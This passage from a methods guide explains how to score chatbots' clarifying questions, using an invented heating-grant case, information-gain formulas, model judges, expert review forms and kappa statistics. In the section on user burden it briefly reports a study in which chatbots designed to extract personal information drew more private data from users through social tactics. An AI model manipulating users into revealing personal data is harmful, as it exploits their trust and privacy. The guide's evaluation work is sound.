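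The bootstrap is a simple way to get the margin right. The program randomly draws as many cases as the test set contains, with replacement, and averages all the runs of the cases it drew. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of these averages form the confidence interval. Handa and Azad ran each question five times and resampled the questions this way.

To compare two conditions, such as joined pieces and gradual disclosure, the program should calculate the difference for each case and then resample those differences. Otherwise, variation in case difficulty will make the effect harder to detect.

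In the grant test, even the households are not fully independent, because four of them share each opening message. The program should therefore draw opening messages and include all four households and all their runs with each one.

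## Scoring what the model asked and when it stopped

In the invented run where the tenant gave facts only on request, the model decided 65% of cases correctly. Unlike that score, the conversation log can show what the model asked, whether the answers mattered, and whether the model had enough facts to decide the case when it stopped asking.

### Eight measures and what they miss

In the table, k is the number of facts in the minimal sufficient set (three for the heating grant). A turn is one message in which the model asks something. A question is needless if its answer can't affect the decision, given what the user has already revealed.

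| Measure | Formula | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ask rate | Conversations with a question before the answer ÷ all conversations | Whether the question was any use |
| Share of decisive facts obtained | Decisive facts obtained ÷ k | That one fact is sometimes enough |
| Facts per turn | Decisive facts obtained ÷ turns | Conversations in which the model never asked |
| Final sufficiency | Conversations in which the gathered facts settle the decision ÷ all conversations | What the model answered, and any needless questions |
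| Final accuracy | Correct decisions ÷ all conversations | Whether the model knew or guessed |
| Answer coverage (F1) | 2PR ÷ (P + R) | Whether the decision was right |
| Early-answer rate | Decisions given before the facts settle them ÷ all conversations | How safe the guess was |
| Over-asking rate | Needless questions ÷ all questions | What each needless question cost the user |

In answer coverage, precision (P) is the share of facts in the model's final answer that match the user's situation, and recall (R) is the share of the user's relevant facts that the answer reflects. Zhang and colleagues use answer coverage for open-ended requests, such as restaurant recommendations.

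The ask rate leaves out replies that answer first and then ask, so labeling them separately would make it more informative. "Would you like help with the form?" shouldn't count as asking, because it doesn't request a fact.

Zhang and colleagues calculate facts per turn only for conversations in which the model asked something. In their November 2026 results, Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered 0.80 facts per turn from the vaguest requests, the best of seven models. But that figure comes from only nine conversations, because the model asked something in just 3.6% of the 250. They also count every hidden fact, needed or not, so a chatbot would get credit for learning the number of bedrooms.

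The share of decisive facts a model asks about can be low even when the conversation is good. If someone over 75 lives in the home, a model that asks about age and then stops has done everything right, but it scores one third. Huang and colleagues also report the share of questions that ask for a fact in the sufficient set. Their formula counts repeats, so a model that asked about income three times and nothing else would score 100%.

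*Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) avoids this by scoring wrong assumptions, repeated questions and irrelevant questions separately. Its penalty for irrelevant questions grows exponentially during the conversation, so that models can ask more freely while the user's intention is still unclear. This penalty suits vague requests better than it suits the grant, where the rule makes the number of bedrooms irrelevant from the start.

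Questions the user can't answer deserve a separate label from needless ones, because a model can't always tell what a user knows. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a study of database queries, an agent told to ask ten questions asked an average of 4.8 that matched a known ambiguity, 2.9 about things that didn't matter and 1.8 that the user couldn't answer.

Some conversations without final sufficiency reach the turn limit while the model is still asking questions, so they don't count as early answers. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) separately reports how often the test forced a final answer. VagueBench ends a conversation as soon as the last hidden fact comes out, so its multi-turn conversations can't show whether a model would have stopped asking on its own.

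In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025) have a judge, rather than the model, decide when to stop. After each turn, the model writes a full answer outside the conversation, and the test ends when the judge finds that the answer fits all the user's preferences. They report the average turn at which this happens and count each failure as the maximum number of turns. With a limit of ten turns, a model that always succeeds on turn six gets the same average as one that succeeds on turn two half the time and otherwise fails. The method would also be unsuitable for a yes-or-no decision, because a model could pass by changing its guess.

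### Lucky guesses and unused facts

Final sufficiency and final accuracy are most useful together. The table shows invented counts for 100 conversations from the same run, assuming the model is right 97% of the time when it has enough facts and about half the time when it doesn't.

| | Correct decision | Wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| **Facts settle the decision** | 32: informed decisions | 1: the model failed to use known facts |
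| **Facts don't settle the decision** | 33: lucky guesses | 34: wrong guesses |

Just over half of the 65 correct decisions are lucky guesses. The model almost always decides correctly once it has the facts, so training it to apply the rule better would barely help. A model with 33 conversations in the top right cell and one in the bottom left would need that training.

The label "lucky" is sometimes unfair, because a model that knows nine applicants in ten qualify may reasonably guess "yes". That guess counts the same as a coin toss in the early-answer rate. A conditional answer such as "Yes, if your landlord agrees" needs its own category because it isn't a final decision. The tester can still check whether the stated condition is the only one left open.

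*When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) makes a similar separation each time an agent asks for help with a search. It measures the share of questions that were right and the share that were right and led to progress. If 8 of 10 questions were right and 6 of those led to progress, the scores are 80% and 60%, and the agent used three quarters of the useful replies. Both scores leave out the times when the agent should have asked but didn't.

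### How much a question can tell the model

These measures treat all decisive facts alike, though a question about age is much more useful than one about income at the start of a grant conversation. Expected information gain measures the difference in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. If the chance that the grant is due is p, the uncertainty about the decision is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

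If each of the three facts is independently true half the time, p is ⅝ and H is 0.954 bits. A question's expected information gain is H minus the average uncertainty left after the reply, with each possible reply weighted by its probability.

If someone is over 75, the grant is due and no uncertainty remains. If nobody is, the chance that the grant is due falls to ¼, which leaves 0.811 bits of uncertainty. The two replies are equally likely, so the average uncertainty left is 0.406 bits and the information gain is 0.549 bits.

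| First question | Chance of a grant after "yes" | Chance of a grant after "no" | Average uncertainty left | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is anyone over 75? | 100% | 25% | 0.406 bits | 0.549 bits |
| Is the household's income low? | 75% | 50% | 0.906 bits | 0.049 bits |
| Has the landlord consented? | 75% | 50% | 0.906 bits | 0.049 bits |
| Are there two bedrooms? | 62.5% | 62.5% | 0.954 bits | 0 bits |

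A question's value changes as the conversation goes on. Once the tenant has said that nobody is over 75, the income question is worth 0.311 bits. If the income is low, the question about consent is worth a full bit, because the two possible outcomes are equally likely and the answer decides between them.

Learning that the income is low raises the uncertainty from 0.811 bits to 1 bit, but the question was still good because the opposite reply would have ended the conversation. The measure therefore averages over the possible replies instead of using the one the tenant gave.

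Huang and colleagues divide the gain by the uncertainty remaining before the question so they can compare early and late questions. On this scale, the first question, about age, scores 0.58, and the last, about consent, scores 1.

The tester has to measure uncertainty about the decision. If the tester measured uncertainty about the household instead, learning any one of the three decisive facts would reduce it by exactly one bit, and so would learning any irrelevant fact that is true of half of all tenants.

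### Two scored conversations

The tenant in the sample instruction is 58 and lives alone on £17,400 a year. The landlord has refused consent, and no grant is due.

Chatbot A asks how many bedrooms the flat has, and the tenant says two. It then asks whether anyone over 75 lives there, and the tenant says no. It answers, "No, the grant is for homes with someone over 75."

Chatbot B asks in one message whether anyone is over 75 and what the household earns, and the tenant answers both questions. It then asks about the landlord, and the tenant says the landlord refused. After asking how long the heating has been off, it answers, "Yes. Nobody is over 75, but your income is low enough and your landlord has agreed."

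| Measure | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Asked before answering | Yes | Yes |
| Decisive facts obtained | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Decisive facts per turn | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Final sufficiency | No | Yes, from turn 2 |
| Final accuracy | Correct | Wrong |
| Answer coverage (F1) | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Early answer | Yes | No |
| Needless questions | 1 of 2 | 1 of 4 |
| Expected gain by turn | 0, then 0.549 bits | 0.704, then 1, then 0 bits |
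| Uncertainty left | 0.811 bits | 0 bits |

Answer coverage treats only the three decisive facts as relevant. Chatbot A's answer reflects only the tenant's age, so its precision is 1, its recall is ⅓ and its F1 is 0.50. Chatbot B gets age and income right but misstates the landlord's position, so its precision, recall and F1 are all ⅔. Chatbot B scores higher even though its decision is wrong, so answer coverage is a poor main measure for a yes-or-no case.

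Chatbot A was right by luck. It would wrongly turn away a tenant with the same income and a willing landlord. Chatbot B gathered everything it needed and then contradicted what the tenant had said, so better questions wouldn't have helped.

### Where the probabilities come from

The ranking of questions depends on how common each fact is. Suppose only one home in 20 has someone over 75, while the other two facts are still true half the time. Asking about age first then gains 0.095 bits, while asking about income first gains 0.223. A model that starts with income makes the better choice, but a tester who assumed even odds would mark it down.

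For an invented grant, the tester can set the probabilities and state them. Open-ended subjects have no such list of possibilities, so researchers use a language model to estimate them. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, do this to choose questions in games of Twenty Questions and in conversations about film preferences. Their method repeats five steps:

1. The model proposes a varied set of possible answers to the puzzle, such as famous people. It discards any that conflict with the replies so far and treats the rest as equally likely.
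2. It writes several candidate questions.
3. For each candidate question and each possible person, it estimates the probability of every reply. The program uses these to calculate the expected gain.
4. It asks the question with the highest gain.
5. It adds the reply to the history and starts again.

The calculation in step 3 uses an equivalent form of expected information gain. If pₙ is the set of reply probabilities when person n is the right answer, and there are N people on the list, the gain is approximately

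H(average of the pₙ) − (H(p₁) + … + H(p_N)) / N.

The first term is how unpredictable the reply is, and the second is how unpredictable it would remain if the model already knew who the person was. In an illustrative example, "Is this person European?" scores 0.97 on the first term and 0.17 on the second, for a gain of 0.80. "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" scores 0.89 and 0.88, for a gain of only 0.01, because the reply is almost as hard to predict even when the model knows who the person is.

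Earlier methods often used only the first term, which would make both questions look good. With GPT-4o guessing celebrities, the full method succeeded in 86% of games, compared with 64% with only the first term, 52% when the method didn't discard guesses that conflicted with earlier replies, and 45% when GPT-4o asked whatever it thought best. Each figure comes from 100 games, so a gap of a few points could be chance, but these gaps are much larger.

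Discarding guesses matters because the model's own estimates are unreliable. Choudhury and colleagues found that models put too much weight on a few possibilities and often proposed ones that earlier replies had excluded. If a tester asks a model "How likely is it that this tenant qualifies?" and puts the number straight into the formula, the result will reflect both errors.

The method also needs a small change for yes-or-no decisions. In Twenty Questions, the program leaves the earlier conversation out of step 3 because the person's identity is enough to predict the next reply. But knowing only that a grant is due doesn't reveal whether the tenant has already given their age, so Choudhury and colleagues advise keeping the conversation in the prompt when the target is this simple.

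The same calculation can score questions after a conversation has ended. Huang and colleagues replay each Twenty Questions game against a fixed list of candidates, 405 in the larger set. When a candidate conflicts with a reply, they reduce its weight rather than removing it, because the reply might be wrong.

As a check on these scores, one graduate-level annotator compared 200 pairs of questions, each pair written for the same point in a game, and judged which question would better narrow the possibilities. The annotator did not see the scores or the hidden answer. The annotator chose the higher-scoring question in 153 pairs (76.5%), compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Agreement was 86.5% when the annotator was most confident.

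This reasonably supports comparing averages over many questions, but a single score could easily be wrong. With only one annotator, we can't know how often two people would agree. The researchers also left out pairs with nearly equal scores, which would have been the hardest to judge.

### Later steps and serious mistakes

Expected information gain measures only the value of the next question. Suppose a council pays a bonus to households that have received exactly one of two earlier grants, and each grant went to half of all households, independently of the other. Asking about either grant alone gives 0 bits of information about eligibility, while asking about both gives 1 bit. A model that always picked the question with the highest immediate gain would therefore prefer any slightly informative question to the two that together determine eligibility.

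Zhang and colleagues saw something similar when they trained Qwen3.5-27B to ask questions. Without a reward for how the rest of the conversation would go, the model recovered nearly as many facts per turn, but the coverage of its final answers fell by 0.06 to 0.07. For a small rule like the grant's, a tester can avoid the problem by working through every possible order of questions.

The measure also doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be. Suppose wrongly telling a tenant "no" loses them £1,000, and wrongly telling them "yes" wastes £30 of their time. At the start, "yes" is the safer guess, with an expected loss of £11.25. It remains safer whatever the tenant says about age, so the age question saves nothing on its own, even though it gains 0.549 bits. Asking all the questions the rule requires would save the full £11.25.

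In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) weigh the expected benefit of a question against the effort it demands from the user, so their method asks more questions when more is at stake. This approach is closer to what users care about, but the tester has to put a value on every kind of mistake as well as estimate the probabilities.

Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, avoid the probabilities. Their 43 tasks involve plans such as delivery routes and staff rotas, and a solver scores each plan from 0 for the best possible to 1 for one that can't be carried out. The regret of a hidden fact is the loss that even the safest plan risks when the planner doesn't know whether the fact holds:

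regret = min over plans x of max(loss of x without the fact, loss of x with the fact).

A regret of zero means that the same plan is best either way, so there is no reason to ask. Regret also depends on what other information the planner has. In a task about booking rides, the requirement that one vehicle return by 10:00 has a regret of 0.353 when the planner has only the written records, but 0.007 when it has every other hidden fact. For a 25-minute limit on rides, regret instead rises from 0 to 0.141. Tang and colleagues calculate both values and count a fact as relevant if either is above zero.

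They also give relevant facts "twins", which sound just as important but can't change the best plan. One twin is the early return of the second vehicle. Four models uncovered 39% to 52% of the relevant facts and 32% to 41% of the twins, so much of the seemingly good questioning was closer to asking about everything. A grant test could use the same control, for example by pairing the landlord's consent with the downstairs neighbour's, which the rule doesn't require.

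For yes-or-no decisions where all mistakes are equally bad, regret is 1 if the fact would change the decision and 0 if it wouldn't. Regret is more informative in tasks where a plan can be partly wrong.

Tang and colleagues score the first plan separately from the last because a rejection reveals that the model missed something. With human operators, 32.9% of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's first plans couldn't be carried out, compared with 7.6% of its final ones. If a simulated tenant can object to a wrong decision, the tester should likewise score the decision the model made before the objection.

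### Order, bundles and leading questions

For the heating grant, question order affects only efficiency, but in medicine an early answer can determine what to ask next. Huang and colleagues compare the sequence of relevant questions a model asked with the correct sequence. They count the fewest insertions, deletions, replacements and swaps of adjacent questions needed to turn one sequence into the other, divide by the length of the longer sequence, and subtract the result from 1.

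In their example of pelvic pain, the right order is how long the pain has lasted, a pregnancy test, and then an examination of the abdomen with a camera. A model scores 0.67 if it swaps the first two, but also if it asks for them in the right order and forgets the third. The order score needs to appear beside the share of facts obtained, or an omission will look like a mistake in order.

Bundling questions into one message can raise the information gained per turn. Chatbot B's opening pair gained 0.704 bits, more than the 0.598 bits its two questions would gain if each were asked first. However, half of all tenants live with someone over 75 and would state their income unnecessarily.

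Relevant questions can still delay an important fact if they are too narrow. In one of Tsaknakis and colleagues' examples, a user who avoids spicy food asks for restaurants in Mumbai. GPT-4o-mini asked about dietary restrictions on its third turn. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct first asked about regions of India, dishes from one of those regions, and festivals, and didn't reach the restriction until its fifth turn.

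Leading questions are harder to detect, because a simulated user who always tells the truth will answer "Your landlord's fine with this, isn't she?" as accurately as a neutral question. Real tenants may simply agree. Suppose the landlord's consent is the only fact left to settle, consent and refusal are equally likely, and half of the tenants whose landlord refused would still say yes. Three quarters of all replies would then be "yes", which gives 0.811 bits of uncertainty about the reply. Knowing the landlord's position would still leave 0.5 bits of that uncertainty, so the question gains only 0.311 bits of information about consent, compared with 1 bit if every tenant answered truthfully. The tester should have leading questions labelled separately, since neither sufficiency nor accuracy will reveal them in a simulation.

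### What questions cost the user

The simplest burden to record is the user's time, measured by the number of questions and the words the user has to read and write. But one conversation can be more tiring than another with the same number of questions. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) also considers how readable each question is and whether there was a good reason to ask it. In its human study, people compare pairs of conversations on the same task, first for how tiring they are overall and then for the burden of the questions. The overall judgement is the better check on the paper's formula for user burden, because the instructions for the second judgement name the components the formula uses.

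Users may also give up. The impatient simulated user described earlier stops answering after three questions. If each grant fact is true half the time, a model that starts with age and asks only what it needs will have enough facts by then in 82% of conversations. Starting with income lowers this to 72%. Reporting final sufficiency after one, two and three questions would show the difference without assuming how patient users are.

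Clarifying questions can also make people check the answer less carefully. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or planning a trip. Half first answered two clarifying questions. Everyone saw one correct response and two that each broke a stated requirement.

The people who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood, but they spent less time reviewing the responses and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were also more likely to accept a mistake in a part of the decision that a question had covered. The responses they received followed the preferences they had just given, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the questions from that of a more personal answer. Either way, this result makes chatbot B's mistake more worrying, because a tenant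 who has just explained that the landlord refused may assume that the chatbot took the refusal into account.

Answering some questions also means giving up privacy. A participant in *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys* (2025) worried about personal questions because "a chatbot will never forget". But people don't always notice the risk. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 502 participants, in which chatbots designed to extract personal information obtained significantly more of it than ordinary ones did. The most effective strategies used the social side of conversation and kept participants' perception of risk low.

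A test that rewards every fact obtained encourages chatbots to ask for facts they don't need. Zhang and colleagues recommend limiting what a chatbot may ask for, auditing questions about sensitive subjects and letting users decline to answer. The tester can mark sensitive facts in the case file and count how often the chatbot asks for one that can't affect the decision. Asking for a tenant's income after learning that their 82-year-old mother lives with them would count.

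The wording also matters, because "Is your household income under £20,000?" settles the same condition as "How much do you earn?" but requires the user to reveal less. Both questions have the same expected information gain about the decision, so the tester needs to count separately how often the model asks for more detail than the rule requires.

### Matching questions to facts with a model judge

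Most of these measures depend on knowing which facts each question asked for. When models write their own questions, a model judge usually identifies them. It receives the case's list of facts, the conversation so far and the new question, and returns every fact the question requests, or "none". It should also be able to return "topic only" for questions such as "What's your situation with the landlord?"

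The judge shouldn't see the user's reply, because "No, she refused" would make almost any question about the landlord look like a question about her consent. The tester also shouldn't reuse the simulated user's matching of questions to facts as the score. If the simulator wrongly refuses to answer a good question, the same mistake would mark the question as irrelevant, and the log would show nothing wrong.

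Huang and colleagues checked the model that matches questions to facts in their clinical cases. It gave the same response to repeated inputs 94% to 98% of the time. But a model can repeat the same mistake, and when they audited 200 responses by hand, only 88% were clearly correct, while 7% were clear mismatches and 5% were borderline. The most common error was matching a question to a related fact, such as treating a question about the type of hair loss as one about how long it had lasted. In the grant test, the equivalent would be giving credit for asking about the landlord's consent when the chatbot asked only whether the landlord knew about the boiler.

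To check a judge, two people should label a few hundred questions independently without seeing its labels. Plain agreement can flatter the judge, because most combinations of a question and a fact don't match. Suppose people find 100 matches among 1,000 combinations, and the judge finds 80 of them and adds 20 false ones. It agrees with the people on 96% of combinations, but a judge that never found a match would agree on 90%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

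κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Here the chance agreement is 82%, so κ is (0.96 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.78. The judge that never finds a match gets 0. The κ between the two people shows how well a judge could reasonably do. The tester should also report missed and false matches for each decisive fact, because an average can hide that a judge handles age well but consent badly.

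The sample should include extra questions that the judge labelled "none", because it may have missed good ones there. The tester can then reweight the results to match the full set. The sample also needs enough questions from every tested model. In Huang and colleagues' audit, clear mismatches made up 5% of the responses to GPT-5's questions and 9% of those to Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking's. With a sample of 200, that difference could be chance. If it were real, the judge would be giving one model more undeserved credit than the other, and adding conversations would not remove the bias.

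## Having experts review the transcripts

Even if the judge matches every question to the right fact, the scores can be wrong if the person who wrote the list of facts left out something important. Suppose a tenant mentions that the boiler gave off an odd smell before it stopped, and the chatbot asks whether the smell is still there. The smell is irrelevant to the heating grant, so the scoring program counts the question as needless. A housing adviser reading the transcript would probably call it the best question in the conversation, since the tenant may have a gas leak.

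An expert can also notice that one question should have come first, that another nudged the tenant towards "yes", or that a decision would be unsafe to act on even though it follows the rule. But at five minutes per transcript, three experts who each read 150 transcripts need 37.5 hours in total, so most testers have time to review only a sample.

### Setting up the review

Reviewers should be people who have these conversations for a living, such as welfare advisers for the grant or family doctors for symptoms. Google, for example, had specialist physicians rate its medical chatbot AMIE. Three reviewers per transcript is a sensible minimum because it allows a majority when reviewers disagree.

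Choosing reviewers who are neither too strict nor too lenient probably reduces disagreement only slightly. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether chatbot responses met written criteria. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, but differences in their strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in judgements. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points.

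Part of the sample should be random, so that the tester can estimate how common each problem is. The rest can come from conversations where the automatic scores look suspicious, such as those with lucky guesses or questions marked as needless. The Oxford team read 30 transcripts closely in total. Reading that many per model is enough to identify kinds of failure but too few to rank models, since a rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about 18 points.

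The tester then replaces the model's name on each transcript with a random code. The tester should also delete any sentence in which the chatbot identifies itself, put all transcripts in the same format, and shuffle them so that reviewers don't read one model's conversations in a block. Some reviewers may still recognise a model's style.

Reviewers should rate the questions before they learn how the conversation ended. A bad result makes the same reasoning look worse, as van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025) showed in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*. They gave 62 supervisors of trainee doctors in Rotterdam six written cases in which a trainee overlooked a second possible diagnosis, for example by treating pneumonia without considering a blood clot in the lung. Each case had two versions that differed only in the ending. On a scale of 1 to 10, where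 the Dutch pass mark is 6, supervisors gave the trainee 6.26 on average when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the patient came to harm. The supervisors scored each case again after writing feedback, and their scores barely changed, which suggests that asking reviewers to reflect won't remove the bias.

This bias also appears outside medicine. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, which replicates a 1988 experiment, cites evidence that basketball coaches change their strategy after narrow losses that give them very little information.

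The rating program should therefore show the conversation one question at a time and collect the ratings for each question before revealing the reply, because replies can bias reviewers too. For example, the reply "No, she refused" makes the question before it look shrewd. After reviewers have rated all the questions, the program should show the chatbot's decision and then the correct answer.

Reviewers need to practice on the same examples before the real ratings begin. In *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice*, five pain-medicine professionals independently scored 25 responses to pilot questions that were not part of the final test. They then met to discuss their differences, including when an incomplete answer becomes a safety concern and how to treat missing advice to seek urgent care.

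Discussion between experts raises their agreement, so agreement rates should come from independent ratings of transcripts that nobody has discussed. In *Multimodal QUD* (2026), two experts rated answers to questions about scientific figures and agreed on their quality 86.8% of the time. After a joint session in which one of them adjusted their standards to fit the other's, they agreed 94.9% of the time on the same set. The higher rate shows that two people can settle on a standard, but not that they would apply it the same way to new material.

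Once all the ratings are in, the reviewers can resolve their differences. They can use a majority vote for yes-or-no items and the median for scales, but they should discuss anything that affects safety. The tester should keep the original ratings, because the agreed ones don't show how much the reviewers differed.

### A rating form

The form below describes three levels for each item, so reviewers don't have to decide for themselves what a "1" means. Reviewers rate each question for relevance, necessity and clarity. Once the chatbot has stopped asking, they rate the order of its questions and whether it missed any. They rate the last two items after seeing the decision and the correct answer.

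| Item | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Has nothing to do with the user's problem | Might matter to some people with this problem | Bears directly on this user's problem |
| Necessity | The user has already answered it, or no answer could change the advice | An answer could change details of the advice | An answer could change the decision or what the user should do at once |
| Clarity | Pushes the user towards an answer or is likely to confuse | Understandable, but asks two things at once or uses an unexplained term | Neutral and easy to answer |
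| Order | An urgent question came late | The order wasted questions but did no harm | Every question came at a sensible point |
| Missed questions | Missed one that could change the decision or an urgent step | Missed one that could change details | Missed nothing important |
| Factual accuracy | A false statement could lead the user to do the wrong thing | A minor error, or a claim that the conversation doesn't support | Everything is true and supported |
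| Final decision | Wrong or unsafe | Right, but the gathered facts don't settle it | Right, safe and settled by the gathered facts |

A question can be relevant but not necessary at that point in the conversation, such as one about income after the tenant has mentioned an 82-year-old mother at home. Reviewers who give a 0 or 1 for missed questions should write down the question they would have asked.

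Suppose a real tenant writes, "I rent a flat and the boiler packed up after giving off a funny smell. Can I get the council's heating grant?" The chatbot asks what the household earns, and the tenant says £17,400. It then asks, "Your landlord's happy for the work to go ahead, isn't she?" and the tenant replies, "Should be." Its last question is "Can you still smell it, and does anyone feel ill?", and the tenant says no to both. The chatbot concludes, "Yes, you qualify, because your income is low and your landlord has agreed." A form the tenant fills in afterwards shows that the landlord had agreed, so the decision is correct.

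| Item | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Income question | Relevance 2, necessity 2, clarity 2 | Income could change the decision |
| Landlord question | Relevance 2, necessity 2, clarity 0 | It invites the tenant to say yes |
| Smell question | Relevance 2, necessity 2, clarity 1 | It could reveal a danger but asks two things at once |
| Order | 0 | The question about danger came last |
| Missed questions | 0 | The chatbot didn't ask whether the landlord had actually said yes, or whether anyone was over 75 |
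| Factual accuracy | 1 | The tenant had only said that the landlord should agree |
| Final decision | 1 | It was right, but "Should be" didn't settle it |

A program that accepted "Should be" as a yes would have recorded a correct decision based on sufficient facts. It would have marked down only the question about the smell.

Testers should report the rating for each item separately rather than add the ratings into a total. In a total, high ratings for several clear questions could offset a low rating for missing a danger.

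Reviewers can also borrow definitions from Ivey and colleagues' test of AI interviewers. In that test, reviewers mark a question as leading if it suggests an expected answer or contains an assumption. They judge a question's clarity by its wording alone, because people sometimes give vague answers to clear questions. Ivey and colleagues also rate how well an interviewer adapts, from 1 (ignores the answers or follows a fixed script) to 4 (repeatedly builds on what the person said). That scale suits open-ended interviews better than the grant example, where asking about age, income and consent in a fixed order works well as long as the chatbot stops once it has enough information.

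### Measuring agreement beyond chance

If two reviewers disagree about which questions were useful, their average rating means little. Suppose they rate 100 questions with these results.

| | Reviewer B: useful | Reviewer B: not useful |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer A: useful** | 60 | 10 |
| **Reviewer A: not useful** | 10 | 20 |

They agree on 80 questions. Each reviewer calls 70% of the questions useful, so by chance alone both would say "useful" 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time and "not useful" 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time, which makes 58% in total. Cohen's kappa, which the previous section used to check a model judge, is therefore

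κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52.

The reviewers achieved about half of the agreement possible beyond chance. A widely used scale calls values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and those from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", but Landis and Koch, who proposed it in 1977, based the boundaries on personal opinion. With only 100 questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.71, and it would be wider if many of the questions came from the same conversations.

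For the three-level items on the form, a weighted kappa makes more sense, because scores of 0 and 2 are a more serious disagreement than scores of 1 and 2. A common weighting counts a two-level gap four times as heavily as a one-level gap.

Cohen's kappa compares only two reviewers. Fleiss' kappa handles three or more by comparing every pair. If two of three reviewers call a question useful, one of the three possible pairs agrees, so that question scores ⅓. If all three agree, it scores 1. The average over all questions replaces the 80% in the example, and chance agreement is calculated from the overall share of each label. Different people can rate different questions, as long as every question gets the same number of ratings.

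Kappa can be very low when nearly all ratings are alike, even if the reviewers usually agree. Suppose two reviewers rate 100 questions. Both call 90 of them useful, and each calls a different 5 of the other 10 not useful. They agree on 90% of the questions. Because each says "useful" 95% of the time, the agreement expected by chance is 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%, so kappa is −0.05.

This also happens with real chatbots. In *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses*, raters gave identical scores on two clinical scales to 98.2% of 110 responses. The weighted kappa was only 0.49, and its confidence interval ran from −0.02 to 1.00, so it provided almost no information about how well the raters agreed.

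*High Agreement and High Prevalence* warns that the problem tends to appear once one label covers more than 60% of cases and recommends a statistic called AC1 instead. AC1 calculates chance agreement as 2q(1 − q), where q is the overall share of "useful" ratings. In the example with 90% agreement, this is 0.095, and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) = 0.89. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* points out that the labels "moderate" and "substantial" don't carry over to AC1.

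These reviewers had an AC1 of 0.89 even though they never agreed that a question was bad. The low kappa is a warning that the sample can't show whether they recognise bad questions. *DischargeBench* (2026), a test of chatbots that explain hospital discharge instructions, had the same problem. Physicians and a model judge gave most conversations a 4 or 5, so they agreed closely on the overall level of quality but couldn't reliably tell which conversations were better.

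It helps to report agreement on each label separately. In the first example, the reviewers gave 60 "not useful" ratings in total, and 40 of those (67%) were on questions where they agreed. In the second example, none of the "not useful" ratings were on questions where they agreed. The tester can then add conversations with poor questions to the sample, since adding more with good questions wouldn't help.

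### Two medical studies worth copying

In *Evaluation of Prompt Design and Internal Reasoning in Chatbot-Based Medical History Taking*, Thawinwisan, Liu and colleagues (2026) at Kyoto University used physicians to check how much of a patient's history a chatbot collects. They compiled 66 primary care cases, mostly from textbooks, with two for each of 33 symptoms. Two physicians independently turned each case into a checklist covering matters such as when the symptom began, past illnesses and family history, and then settled their differences.

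Six people without medical training played the patients. For each case, the same person played the patient with all five chatbots, so that differences in acting wouldn't favour one of them. Three other steps are worth copying: the researchers gave each transcript a random six-digit code, three physicians independently marked each checklist item as covered or not, and the majority decided when they disagreed.

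The three physicians agreed unanimously on 81.9% of items. On the rest, one of the three pairs agreed, so average agreement between pairs was 0.819 + 0.181/3 = 0.879. Fleiss' kappa was 0.753, which implies a chance agreement of about 0.51. That is expected when the physicians mark somewhat over half of the items as covered, so lopsided ratings don't distort kappa in this study.

Four of the five chatbots ran on Qwen3-14B. They had either a detailed prompt on how to take a medical history or a minimal prompt, and either reasoned before each reply or didn't. The fifth was a commercial symptom checker that asked multiple-choice questions. The team used it in August 2025.

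| Chatbot | All items covered | Family history covered | Social history covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed prompt, with reasoning | 72.3% | 98.2% | 45.3% |
| Minimal prompt, with reasoning | 60.5% | 58.9% | 19.3% |
| Detailed prompt, no reasoning | 59.8% | 7.1% | 12.0% |
| Minimal prompt, no reasoning | 54.0% | 21.4% | 21.1% |
| Multiple-choice symptom checker | 51.1% | 3.6% | 11.4% |

Without reasoning, the chatbot with the detailed prompt covered family history even less often than the one with the minimal prompt. The detailed prompt put family history near the end, and the researchers stopped every conversation after 15 turns without telling the chatbot about the limit, so it probably ran out of turns while still asking about symptoms. The set-up also affected the social history scores, because the detailed prompt told the chatbot to ask only about smoking and alcohol, while the checklist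 included other topics such as occupation.

The detailed prompt had a further advantage because one of the textbooks it drew on also supplied some of the cases, so a chatbot that followed the prompt was likely to ask about the items on the checklist. The physicians could also recognise the multiple-choice checker by its format, despite the coded labels. Thawinwisan and colleagues acknowledge that higher coverage does not necessarily mean a better diagnosis or a safer patient. Coverage also does not reward stopping early or penalise pointless questions, so anyone adapting the method should combine it with ratings of how necessary each question was.

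The second study, *Large language model evaluation and feedback of transcribed simulated physician-patient verbal interactions* (Nolan and Burke, 2026), tested whether a language model can review transcripts in place of physicians. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and one physician scored transcripts of 12 encounters in which third-year medical students, rather than chatbots, interviewed actors playing a patient with chest pain. The raters marked whether the student had obtained each of 55 pieces of history and whether the student had told the patient each of 19 things about the assessment, the plan and what to do next.

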